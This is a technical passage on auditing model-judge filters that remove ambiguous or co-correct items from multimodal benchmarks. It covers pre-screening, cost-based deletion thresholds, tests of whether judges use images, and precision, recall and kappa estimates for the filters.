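The spatial group consists mostly of driving scenes and surveillance images. Joshi and colleagues attribute its high deletion rate mainly to low resolution, but the judge applied that label less often than two others. It marked 3,285 of the spatial items as ambiguous, 2,639 as wrongly keyed and 1,775 as too low in resolution, and an item could have more than one label. Their explanation may still be right, because a question about a blurred car can look ambiguous due to the blur. But a benchmark builder could not tell from these labels how many items had a second right answer.

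"Ambiguous" also covers more here than questions with a second correct option. Joshi and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into open ones where they could, and their judge checks whether a question has other valid answers without access to the distractors. A question could therefore fail this test and still be sound as a multiple-choice item. For example, "What is on the table?" has more than one good answer if the table holds a teapot and a vase, but only one if the options include the teapot and not the vase.

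Joshi and colleagues deliberately chose a strict policy. They acknowledge that a judge may mistake valid specialist reasoning for a fault, and that their filter may remove some valid hard questions. They accept this loss because they have more questions than they need. To keep the benchmark difficult, they also reserve up to 20% of each subset for questions that every model failed but the judge approved.

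The prompt may add to the judge's strictness. It states that no state-of-the-art model could answer the question, although the pre-screen used only small models. This gives the judge some reason to treat the question as flawed, when in many cases a larger model could have answered it.

Another project suggests that many such items are sound. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found 695 items that twelve models, including some of the strongest at the time, had all failed. People confirmed a fault in only 27.8% of them. On the seven benchmarks that both projects used, the DatBench judge rejected 46% of the items that all of DatBench's models had failed. Stronger models should fail fewer sound items, so the share of faulty items should be higher in *MMGist*, not lower. The comparison is loose, because the 27.8% also covers eleven other benchmarks and the two projects defined faults differently.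 Only a human audit of the deleted items could settle how many were sound.

### What the DatBench pre-screen leaves unchecked

An ambiguous question reaches the DatBench judge only if none of the 27 models gives the answer in the key. If even one model happens to give that answer, the question stays in the benchmark unchecked. This step therefore cannot produce the "strictly noise-free" benchmark that Joshi and colleagues hope for.

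Suppose an item has two equally defensible options and each model picks between them at random. The chance that all 27 avoid the key is 0.5²⁷, or about 1 in 134 million. Real models share preferences, so the true chance is higher, but it is still low unless almost every model prefers the same wrong option. In general, if each model independently matches the key with probability *r*, the item reaches the judge with probability

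(1 − *r*)²⁷.

This is 58% when *r* is 2%, but only 6% when *r* is 10%.

DatBench reduces the role of luck in the questions it keeps as multiple-choice by asking each one several times with the options in a different order. A model gets credit only if it is right every time. With four options and four orders, a model that picks at random between two defensible answers would get credit one time in 16. All 27 models would then fail an ambiguous question about 17% of the time. That is much better than the 1 in 134 million chance if each question were asked only once, but most ambiguous questions would still get through. Rotating the options also doesn't help when a model consistently prefers the wording of the answer key.

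The pre-screen also selects items that have no effect on the ranking of the 27 models, because an item that every model fails lowers all their scores equally. An ambiguous item that some models pass and others fail can change their order, but the pre-screen never sends such items to the judge. Items that every model fails matter more for future models, which may be able to solve the sound ones.

A later selection step may catch some of the remaining ambiguous items. This step, used for the smaller version of DatBench, favors items that models with high overall scores are more likely to answer correctly than models with low scores. If models choose between two defensible answers more or less at random, success on the item will correlate only weakly with overall score, so the item is less likely to be selected. The larger version, DatBench-Full, skips this step and keeps every item that passed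 the earlier filters.

Yuan and colleagues use a wider pre-screen, which includes both items that every model failed and items on which the models' answers are split. One rule selects an item if the most common answer has less than 1.5 times as many votes as the second. A distractor that is also correct could easily produce such a near tie. Another rule selects items on which more than half the answers agree on an answer other than the key. After removing items that were too easy or did not need the image, they had 8,831 left, and the rules selected 5,477 of them (62%). The judges have far more items to review than in DatBench, but these include many of the ambiguous ones that an all-fail rule would miss.

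### Sending flagged items to a person

In MMGist, a panel of five models judges each selected item, and people review the items that the panel flags as faulty. The reviewers confirmed that 1,569 items were faulty and removed them. Human review can keep sound items from being removed because of a mistaken flag, but it does not catch faulty items that the panel misses, since reviewers see only the flagged ones.

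*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule for 33,027 machine-written multiple-choice questions about images. Two models answered each question and could also call it ambiguous. If they disagreed, or if either called the question ambiguous, a person fixed or discarded it. This cut human review by more than 90%. In samples checked before and after the whole process, the share of correct questions rose from 86% to 97% for everyday photographs, from 88% to 99% for documents, and from 86% to 95% for scenes from robotics and first-person video. The samples measured correctness in general, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from removing second right answers.

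Some items remain doubtful even after review. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of a very hard exam for AI models, kept 668 items unchanged, sent those with a repairable fault for revision, and put the rest in an "uncertain" pool. Such a pool is a sensible option for a benchmark builder who cannot settle a question but does not want to lose it. Comparing scores with and without the pool would show whether the doubtful items affect the result.

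The most efficient approach is probably to use the judge's scores to select items for human review, then let the reviewers decide what to do with them. In VMCBench, the annotators found faults in about 29% of the items they checked with a score below 5 and about 5% of those with a score of 5, so checking low-scoring items found nearly six times as many faults for the same effort. Reviewers can also choose the right remedy, such as a new distractor or a corrected key, whereas an automatic deletion rule can only remove the item.

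### Setting the threshold from the costs

A builder who has to act on the score alone can compare two costs. Let *L* be the cost of losing a sound item and *K* the cost of keeping a faulty one. If a share *u* of the items with a given score are sound, deleting one of them has an expected cost of *uL*, and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − *u*)*K*. Deletion is the better choice when

*K*/*L* > *u*/(1 − *u*).

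The right-hand side is the number of sound items the builder loses for each faulty item removed. With AutoConverter's figures, this number is about 1.04 at scores 1 and 2, 1.7 at score 3, 5.3 at score 4 and 19 at score 5.

A builder who considers keeping a faulty item as bad as deleting a sound one should therefore delete nothing, not even the items with a score of 1. A builder willing to lose three sound items to remove one faulty item should delete those with scores of 1 to 3. Deleting the items with a score of 4 makes sense only if keeping a faulty item is more than about five times as bad as losing a sound one.

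The next table applies these figures to all 9,450 converted items. The numbers are estimates based on the assumption that the sample of top-scoring items was representative.

| Scores deleted | Sound items lost | Faulty items removed | Faulty share of the remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| 1–2 | 135 | 130 | 7.2% |
| 1–3 | 387 | 277 | 5.8% |
| 1–4 | 920 | 379 | 5.0% |

For future benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues recommend the rule in the last row, which keeps only items with a score of 5. This would waste a lot of work if people had written the questions. It is more reasonable for AutoConverter, which took at most 500 questions from each of its 20 source datasets and could often convert more to replace the discarded ones. But even this rule, the strictest, removes less than half of the faulty items, because the rest have a score of 5.

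If a human reviewer always reaches the right verdict and checking an item costs *R*, review is the cheapest choice when *R* is lower than both *uL* and (1 − *u*)*K*. Suppose a replacement question costs $10, a check costs $3, and the builder values the removal of a faulty item at $30. For an item with a score of 4, deletion has an expected cost of $8.40 and keeping it costs $4.80, so the check is cheaper than either. The same is true at scores 1 to 3. For an item with a score of 5, keeping it costs only $1.50, which is less than the check. At these prices, the best policy is to review everything below 5, as Zhang and colleagues did for VMCBench.

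Losing a sound item also matters more on a small benchmark. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the score (its typical random error) is about 0.41 percentage points on 9,450 items, and it rises only to 0.44 if the builder deletes the 1,299 items with a score below 5. On 49 items, the size of the smallest set in JAMMEval, the standard error is 5.7 points, and losing seven items raises it to 6.2. These figures assume that the lost items are no harder or easier than the rest. If the judge tends to reject hard items, deletion also raises the scores.

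AutoConverter's percentages don't carry over directly to another project, because they describe one judge, one prompt, and items that had already been through repair. A builder needs to have people check a sample of items at each score, including the scores the filter would let through, and then calculate *u* from the results. For a pairwise check, the relevant score is each item's highest.

The threshold may also stop working when the judge model changes. Zhang and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4o, released three months apart, grade the same open-ended answers to questions about images. Both versions ranked the tested models identically, but the newer one gave consistently higher scores, by 6%, often because it awarded 1.0 where the older one gave 0.9. The experiment tested answer grading, but a similar shift would also matter when looking for ambiguous items. If a builder flags distractors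 that score 0.95 or more, a change from 0.9 to 1.0 would flag an item that had previously passed. The builder should record the exact model version and check a new sample before using the old threshold with a different version.

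## Whether the judge uses the image

A judge's scores can look sensible even when they depend little on the image. In the market photograph, the judge might justify its flag with "Oranges are visible at the top of the bag". It could produce that sentence either because it detected the oranges or because bags and oranges often appear together at market stalls.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions about pictures without supplying any pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark testing, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. These descriptions were not noticeably different from ones based on a real image. A judge's convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that it used the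 image, although the models in this study were answering questions rather than judging them, and their images were missing rather than ignored.

### Judges that follow the text

A judge may also perceive a detail correctly and still favour text that contradicts it. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated this failure from misperception by giving judges a correct response and a copy with a wrong visual detail, such as a colour or a count. When a judge failed to prefer the correct response, they asked it directly about the image.

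Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong response in 30.5% of comparisons. In 14.0% of comparisons it also got the direct question wrong, but in 16.4% it answered correctly and still misjudged the responses. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model built for judging, the corresponding figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. Both models are small, but the results suggest that better vision alone would not be enough to correct a judge's errors.

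In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had the judge compare two answers to a question about an image, a format closer to the pairwise check. Removing the image reduced GPT-4o's agreement with human preferences only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.5% on one set of comparisons and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another.

The judges mostly preferred the more informative answer. On the first set, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the other one. People preferred the more informative answer in about two-thirds of cases, so a judge could do fairly well on this set without the image by choosing that answer. Multiple-choice options are much shorter than these answers, which leaves less room for one to seem more informative.

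### How 26 judges responded to missing and mismatched images

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 multimodal models as judges on 1,804 samples from 29 benchmarks. Each judge receives an image, a question and a response, and scores the response from 1 to 10. It then scores the same response again after a controlled change to the input.

Five of the nine changes should lower the score: a black image, an empty question, both at once, an unrelated question, and an unrelated image. The other four should make little difference: adding an accurate caption to the question, attaching an irrelevant image to a text-only task, altering the image without changing its meaning, and printing words from the question on the image.

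Bias-deviation (BD) measures how far the score falls when it should. If *y* is the original score and *y*′ the new one, BD is the average of

max(*y* − *y*′, 0) / (*y* − 1)

over samples with an original score above 1. A fall from 9 to 3 gives 0.75, and a fall from 9 to 1 gives the maximum of 1. Bias-conformity (BC) measures how steady the score remains when it should not change, and is the average of

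1 − |*y* − *y*′| / max(*y* − 1, 10 − *y*).

A change from 9 to 8 gives 0.875. High values are good on both measures.

The judges nearly always reacted to an unrelated question, with a mean BD of 0.98, but the mean was only 0.52 for an unrelated image and 0.29 for a black one. They were much better at noticing a mismatch between two pieces of text than a problem with the image. Mean BC ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 across the four harmless changes.

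| Judge | BD, black image | BD, unrelated image | Average of all nine measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
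| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

A BD of 0.19 is equivalent to a fall in score from 9 to about 7.5, so GPT-5.1 typically still gave a good score to a response about an image it could not see. General ability is a poor guide to whether a judge uses the image, since o3 was a strong reasoning model but did much worse than Claude Opus 4.5. Training a model specifically to judge did not solve the problem either, and LLaVA-Critic-72B had a lower average than the 7B version.

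Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, which may have helped the Gemini judges, although Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly as well. BD is also a limited measure of whether a judge uses images, because a judge might examine a real photograph carefully and still fail to flag a black rectangle.

### How explanations changed the verdicts on wrong answers

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept the image and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. Their main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to induce false descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini answered all of them, getting 96 wrong and 84 right, and also wrote the explanations.

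Fourteen judges assessed each answer as definitely or probably correct, or definitely or probably incorrect. They did so with no explanation and under several other conditions:

- **Plain:** an ordinary justification of 80 to 100 words, written after the answer.
- **Chain of thought:** the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini produced along with the answer.
- **Persuasive:** a version rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques.
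- **Controls:** generic text with no details about the question, or reasoning borrowed from a different question.

The next table gives the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted as definitely or probably correct.

| Judge | No explanation | Plain | Chain of thought | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% | 32.3% | 36.5% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 60.7% |
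| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.4% | 67.0% | 69.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 82.3% | 87.5% | 84.5% |
| Mean of all 14 | 57.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 70.1% |

A plain justification was as effective as deliberate persuasion. The explanations made judges accept more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The judges became more lenient but not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Generic text did not make them more lenient, and borrowed reasoning made every judge stricter, which suggests that the explanation has to support the specific answer.

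Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges that did not become more lenient, but Luna still accepted over 60% of the wrong answers. On a separate set of questions about objects in everyday scenes, plain explanations raised Luna's acceptance of wrong answers from 25.0% to 29.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 7.5% to 9.2%.

The questions in the main set were hard, and the judges answered only 52.1% of them correctly on their own. But the effect also appeared on 70 easy questions, where the judges were 93.2% accurate. Persuasive explanations raised their acceptance of deliberately wrong answers from about 16% to 23%. The commercial models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so a builder who allows more reasoning may get better results.

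Cai and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones for 11 of the judges. Without explanations, these judges rejected 42.6% of wrong answers and 25.9% of correct ones when they had the real image, a gap of 16.7 points. With a blank image, the gap shrank to 5.6 points. The judges therefore got useful information from the images, but not enough to be reliable on this set.

### What carries over to a pairwise check

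In both of these studies, the judge scores one answer without an answer key, whereas a pairwise check normally supplies a key. The percentages therefore don't carry over to pairwise checks, but verdicts probably depend only weakly on the image there too, since the same kinds of model process the same kinds of input.

The judge's errors may also lean in a different direction when it filters ambiguous questions. It would flag clear questions if it accepted distractors too easily, but miss ambiguous ones if it relied too heavily on the answer key. Neither study shows which tendency is stronger.

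In an ambiguity filter, the judge's prompt can include explanations from the builder's notes, such as AutoConverter's reasons for choosing its distractors. Builders should leave these out, because an argument that a distractor is tempting but wrong could sway the verdict. Visual hints carry a similar risk. When Cai and colleagues added a red box around the object named in a candidate answer, the mean acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 42.5% with a plain explanation to 49.7%.

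The judge's own written reasoning can also affect its score. In the same study, six open-source judges rated wrong answers higher when they reasoned first, even without an outside explanation. The mean rating rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, Lee and colleagues ran four models both with and without built-in reasoning, and all four did better with it. Asking for a reason before the score may therefore help or hurt, depending on the judge.

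Changing the prompt brings modest gains. Lee and colleagues told three judges to inspect the image, question and response separately before reaching a verdict, and the judges' average scores rose by 0.006 to 0.066. Cai and colleagues found that telling judges to be conservative in accepting answers made them accept fewer wrong ones, but still more than they accepted without explanations. In an ambiguity filter, the same instruction could make the judge miss more co-correct distractors.

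Zou and colleagues had more success when the judge first corrected both answers against the image, then compared the originals with the corrected text. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, while having it write a caption first did not help. In a pairwise version, the judge could identify which parts of each option the picture supports before giving a score. This would take roughly twice as long, and it hasn't been tested for finding ambiguous items.

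### Rerunning the check without the right image

A benchmark builder can test whether the judge uses the image by repeating the ambiguity check on a sample of items, once without images and once with images from other items. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also compares responses with and without an image, because the output alone is not enough to tell whether a model used the image.

The prompt should stay exactly the same, with no mention of the missing image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told there was no image and asked to guess. A judge told that the image is missing may therefore behave differently from one that ignores an image in normal use. Substituting a black image also works and keeps the input format unchanged.

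Counting all unchanged verdicts can be misleading, because most distractors are clearly wrong. If a judge flags 5% of pairs in each of two completely unrelated runs, the verdicts will still agree on

0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%

of pairs. The number of flags that survive is more informative. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 pairs, and a second run with the correct images repeats 45 of those flags. If a run without images repeats 40, the pictures have little to do with most of the flags. If it repeats only eight, the pictures matter a great deal.

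Some flags should remain even without the original image. "The cyan cup" and "the light blue cup" overlap whatever the picture shows, so a person needs to read the remaining flags and set such cases aside. For the swapped-image run, a similar scene is probably a harder test than an unrelated one. For example, if the new photograph shows a woman with an empty paper bag, the flag on "a bag of oranges" should disappear.

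The builder could also let the judge answer "cannot tell from the image", but should not rely on the judge to use that option. When Lee and colleagues allowed judges to abstain, GPT-5 mini did so on 17.2% of samples and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 6.5%, although more than half of the samples had missing or mismatched evidence.

### Matching the resolution and video frames

The judge should receive images at the same resolution as the tested models. SpaceDG's judge instead worked from clean images. A judge that gets a blurrier version may miss that a distractor is also correct, or it may flag an item because it cannot make out the details, as may have happened with many of DatBench's removals. Many model services shrink large images automatically, so two models sent the same file may process different versions of it.

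Cai and colleagues tested nine judges on heavily compressed or noisy images and found little change. Without explanations, the judges rejected 40.9% of wrong answers on clean images, 44.4% on compressed ones and 42.5% on noisy ones. Resolution may still matter, because the judges already did badly on clean images and not every question depends on small details.

If video frames are *g* seconds apart and an event lasts *e* seconds, the chance that a frame captures it is *e*/*g* when *e* < *g*. At VNU-Bench's average gap of about 27 seconds, a five-second event had roughly an 18% chance of appearing in a frame. With 64 frames instead of eight, the gap would be 3.4 seconds, so at least one frame would capture the event.

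Giving a model more video frames usually improves its accuracy, but not always. In *Frame Differential On-Policy Self-Distillation for Video Reasoning* (2026), one model answered 42.8% of 500 questions correctly with four evenly spaced frames and 48.6% with up to 16. On 8.0% of the questions, however, it answered correctly with a smaller selection of frames but not with the larger one.

The choice of frames also matters. *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025) reports much better results from frames spread across the whole video than from consecutive frames. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark on brief events, 64 evenly spaced frames covered 582 of 609 events, while two methods for selecting relevant frames covered between 559 and 567. Three models given every frame for 43 questions answered only 9, 5 and 13 correctly, so a judge can misinterpret the evidence even when it has it.

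Tested models may use different numbers of frames, and *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues, 2025) calls for a standard sampling method for each benchmark. Without one, the builder can run the judge with both the smallest and the largest number of frames that tested models are likely to receive. A distractor that is correct given the larger set of frames is still a second correct answer, even if the smaller set omits the evidence. If the smaller set does not show enough to support the answer key, the item has a different fault.

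A judge that gives the same verdict when shown different frames may still be using the video. *TempCore* (2025) found that the choice of frames made little difference for most questions in the video benchmarks it examined. The share of questions for which the right frames clearly helped ranged from 5.6% on a benchmark of short clips to 36.0% on one of long videos.

### Planting distractors that only the image reveals

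In the most direct test, the builder deliberately adds distractors that are also correct. It should be impossible to tell from the text alone that they are correct, as with "a bag of oranges" in the market photograph.

Each planted item needs two images: one in which the oranges are visible and the judge should flag the distractor, and one in which the bag is plainly empty and the judge should not. The question and options stay the same. The builder can take two photographs or edit one, and should have a person confirm that the distractor is correct in the first image and wrong in the second. Colours, counts and positions, which Park and colleagues altered in their responses, are suitable details to vary.

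The judge passes only if it gets both images right. A judge that relies entirely on the text will give the same verdict twice and fail every pair. One that flags at random with probability *f* will pass

*f*(1 − *f*)

of the pairs, which is never more than 25%. A pass rate well above that shows that the image affects the verdict. It does not show how many natural faults the judge would catch, since planted ones may be easier to find.

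When the judge fails, the builder can ask it directly whether there are oranges in the bag. If the answer is wrong, the judge may need a sharper image, more frames or better vision. If the answer is right, the judge has detected the oranges but failed to apply that information to the distractor, so a different prompt or judge is more likely to help than a better image.

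## Measuring how often the filter is wrong

Checking the flagged items shows how many of them are sound items flagged by mistake, which gives the filter's precision. Estimating its recall also requires checking the kept items, a much larger group, because any ambiguous items that the judge missed are there.

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests, which they call partial verification bias, because doctors rarely take a biopsy from someone whose scan looks normal. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, a test seems to catch more disease than it does if only people with positive results get the definitive check.

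### How to run the audit

1. Archive every removed item with its original wording and the judge's scores.
2. Draw a random sample from the flagged items and another from the kept ones.
3. Mix the two samples and hide the judge's verdicts, scores and reasons.
4. Have at least two people label every item in the mix independently.
5. Settle their disagreements through discussion or a third person, but store the first labels too.
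6. Weight the results by the size of each pile, then report precision, recall and the share of ambiguous items left in the released set.

The labellers should have the full image or video, even when the judge did not. If they see only the same eight frames of a video, they will miss the same brief events and call the item sound. They should also mark every option they would accept before they learn which one the answer key lists. For the market photograph, a labeller who marks both "a paper bag" and "a bag of oranges" has found the ambiguity without being asked a leading question.

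Hiding the verdict matters because people tend to follow a suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators did subjective labelling tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, and the model then seemed much more accurate when the researchers scored it against the resulting labels. For some labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56.

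The judge's output can still be useful after the first round of labelling. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from text in several languages, annotators saw the model's labels only after choosing their own, and the model's labels sometimes revealed something they had overlooked. A judge could similarly help annotators spot a few oranges at the edge of a photograph. A builder who lets annotators revise their labels after seeing the judge's should report results for both rounds, since the second set will lean towards the judge's labels.

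The flagged and kept questions need the same review. If a panel of experts studies the flagged questions while one person skims the kept ones, that person will miss some of the ambiguity and the filter's recall will look too high.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are ambiguous, and that the judge flags 60 of them along with 90 sound items.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
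| Ambiguous | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40%, because 60 of the 150 flagged items are ambiguous, and recall is 60%, because the filter catches 60 of the 100 ambiguous items. If the builder deletes everything flagged, the share of ambiguous items falls from 10% to 4.7% (40 of 850). A perfect solver's expected score rises from 95% to about 97.6%, but 90 sound items are also deleted.

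The builder doesn't know these totals and has to estimate them. If the auditors label 75 flagged items and 85 kept ones, they will find on average 30 ambiguous items in the first group and four in the second. Pooling these counts gives a recall of 30/34, or 88%, which is far too high because the auditors have checked half of the flagged items but only a tenth of the kept ones. Each flagged item in the sample should therefore count as two and each kept item as ten, which gives an estimate of 60/(60 + 40), or 60%.

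In general, let *F* and *K* be the sizes of the flagged and kept piles, and let *x* and *y* be the shares of ambiguous items in the two samples. Then *x* estimates the precision, *y* estimates the ambiguity left in the released set, and recall is

*Fx* / (*Fx* + *Ky*).

This estimate depends heavily on the four ambiguous items found in the kept pile. If the auditors had found two, the estimated recall would be 75%, and if they had found six, it would be 50%. Either count could easily occur by chance in a sample of 85.

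*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients, 400 of whom have normal scans. Forty of those 400 have a biopsy anyway. The weighted recall of the scan is 87% if the biopsies find one case of disease and 77% if they find two, so a single patient changes the result by ten points.

Labeling more of the kept items would make the estimate more precise. With 340 labels instead of 85, the estimated recall would typically fall between about 56% and 65%. The builder can also make the audit more efficient by sampling more heavily just below the judge's score threshold, where many of the missed items probably are, and weighting that range separately. Some of the lowest-scoring items should still be labeled, because a judge that overlooks the oranges entirely will rate the distractor as clearly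 wrong.

If the builder rewrites flagged items instead of deleting them, the new versions form a third group that needs its own sample.

### Why agreement with people can look high

In the same example, the judge and the auditors agree on 870 of the 1,000 items, or 87%, even though the judge misses 40% of the ambiguous items. A program that never flags anything would agree with the auditors more often, on 90% of the items, because 90% of them are sound.

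Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side flags an item, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here the judge flags 15% of the items and the auditors mark 10% as ambiguous, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90, or 78%. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or 0.41. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

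The mix of accepted and rejected items in the sample also affects raw agreement. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), GPT-5 filtered pairs of questions and database queries, and people agreed with 70% of its verdicts on 15 accepted and 15 rejected pairs. Because the verdicts split evenly, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40. This kappa is almost the same as in the worked example, although raw agreement is 17 points lower.

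### What BenchMarker measured

*BenchMarker* reports real cases in which useless judges reached high agreement. Balepur and colleagues assembled 8,042 human judgements on multiple-choice questions to test language-model judges. Of these, 4,123 came from an earlier study of student exams and 3,419 were new labels on questions from AI benchmarks. Both sets record whether a question breaks one of the 19 writing rules. The other 500 concern unrelated faults, such as whether the question appears online. The researchers compared 23 models as judges of writing errors and gave them only text.

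| Judge | Accuracy, AI benchmarks | Kappa | Accuracy, student exams | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Always "not flawed" | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

On the student exams, Gemma-3 27B had higher accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Pro but found almost none of the errors, so a builder who chose between them by accuracy would have picked the wrong judge.

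The rule closest to co-correct distractors requires a single best answer. On this rule, the open model Command R agreed with people at a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.94 for spotting "none of the above" among the options. Balepur and colleagues instead chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for the single-best-answer rule because it agreed with people most often after correcting for chance, so its kappa should be at least as high. Still, the gap between the two rules suggests that a second right answer is much harder to detect than a forbidden phrase.

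One of the researchers labelled the benchmark questions, and a second person relabelled 50 of them for each rule. The two agreed at least 85% of the time on every rule, but agreement, like the judge's accuracy, can be high just because faults are rare. An agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 if both people find a fault in half of the items, but only 0.17 if both find one in 10%.

Balepur and colleagues used GPT-5's verdicts to select roughly equal numbers of flawed and sound benchmark questions, so that rare faults would appear often enough to study. This is sensible for comparing judges, but estimating a judge's recall on a whole benchmark requires weighting the results, as in the worked example.

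*BenchMarker*'s judge flagged 10% of MMLU and 22% of MMLU-Pro for having more than one correct option. These are rates of flags, not of ambiguity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a standard correction, which here becomes

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + recall − 1),

where specificity is the share of sound items that the judge leaves alone. In the worked example, the flag rate is 15%, specificity is 810/900, or 90%, and recall is 60%. The formula gives 0.05/0.50, or 10%, which is correct. It is most useful when a builder has audited one batch of items and wants to estimate the ambiguity in a similar batch without labelling it.

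The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both batches. If its error rates were the same on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the true rise would be larger than 12 points, because the judge's mistakes make the measured difference smaller than the real one. But MMLU-Pro has more distractors per question, which gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so false alarms may account for part of the rise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a biology test in which the judge's reliability varied between the models it was grading. With a shared correction, several estimates put the models in the wrong order with high confidence. For an ambiguity filter, it would be safer to measure the error rates separately for different kinds of question, such as counting objects and reading signs.

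### High figures from other tasks

Some judges achieve far better results than these, but on different decisions. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports 97.6% precision, 95.5% recall and a kappa of 0.92 in a human review of 570 answers to questions about images. The judge reviewed answers that the benchmarks' official scoring had marked wrong, without seeing the images. Deciding whether a short answer means the same as the answer key is much easier than deciding whether a different answer is also true of a picture.

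*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 98% precision for a judge that looked for invalid questions among 100 school mathematics problems. About 30 of the problems were invalid, 28 of them because of faulty automatic grading. Only one was ambiguous, which is too few to show whether the judge is good at finding ambiguous questions.

### An audit of a filter for co-correct distractors

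*Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA*, by Hsia, Lipton and Singh, contains the audit closest to the subject. They studied how models choose between a right answer and a near miss when web pages mention the near miss more often. For a question about the original Broadway cast of *Wicked*, for example, the right answer is Kristin Chenoweth and the near miss is Ariana Grande, who appeared in the film. Near misses are good distractors, but occasionally one also answers the question as asked.

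To find these cases, Hsia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare each distractor with the answer key and label it "distinct", "co-correct" or "unsure". The judge received the question, the key and the distractor, but not the web pages. They removed every item with at least one "co-correct" label.

| Question set | Where the distractors came from | Items | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Human-written answers to other readings of the question | 875 | 79 | 9.0% |
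| AmbigQA-Extracted | A model's selection from web pages | 715 | 167 | 23.4% |
| SituatedQA | Answers that are correct for other dates | 792 | 118 | 14.9% |

The filter removed a much larger share of the items with machine-selected distractors. This may mean that more of them were ambiguous, but the same pattern would appear if the judge wrongly flagged more of them.

One author then checked 75 of the judge's decisions, each about a single distractor. Of the 53 distractors that the filter had kept, one was clearly co-correct. Of the 22 it had removed, eight were co-correct, nine were distinct, and the author was still unsure about five after looking up the facts.

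The filter discards many valid distractors. Of the 22 removed cases in the sample, 8 were judged co-correct, a precision of 36%. Precision would be 59% if all five unsure cases were also co-correct. With only 22 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 36% runs from about 20% to 57%. If the sample was typical, around 150 of the 364 removed items were sound. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removes valid cases, and they accept this because they want clear-cut questions for comparing methods.

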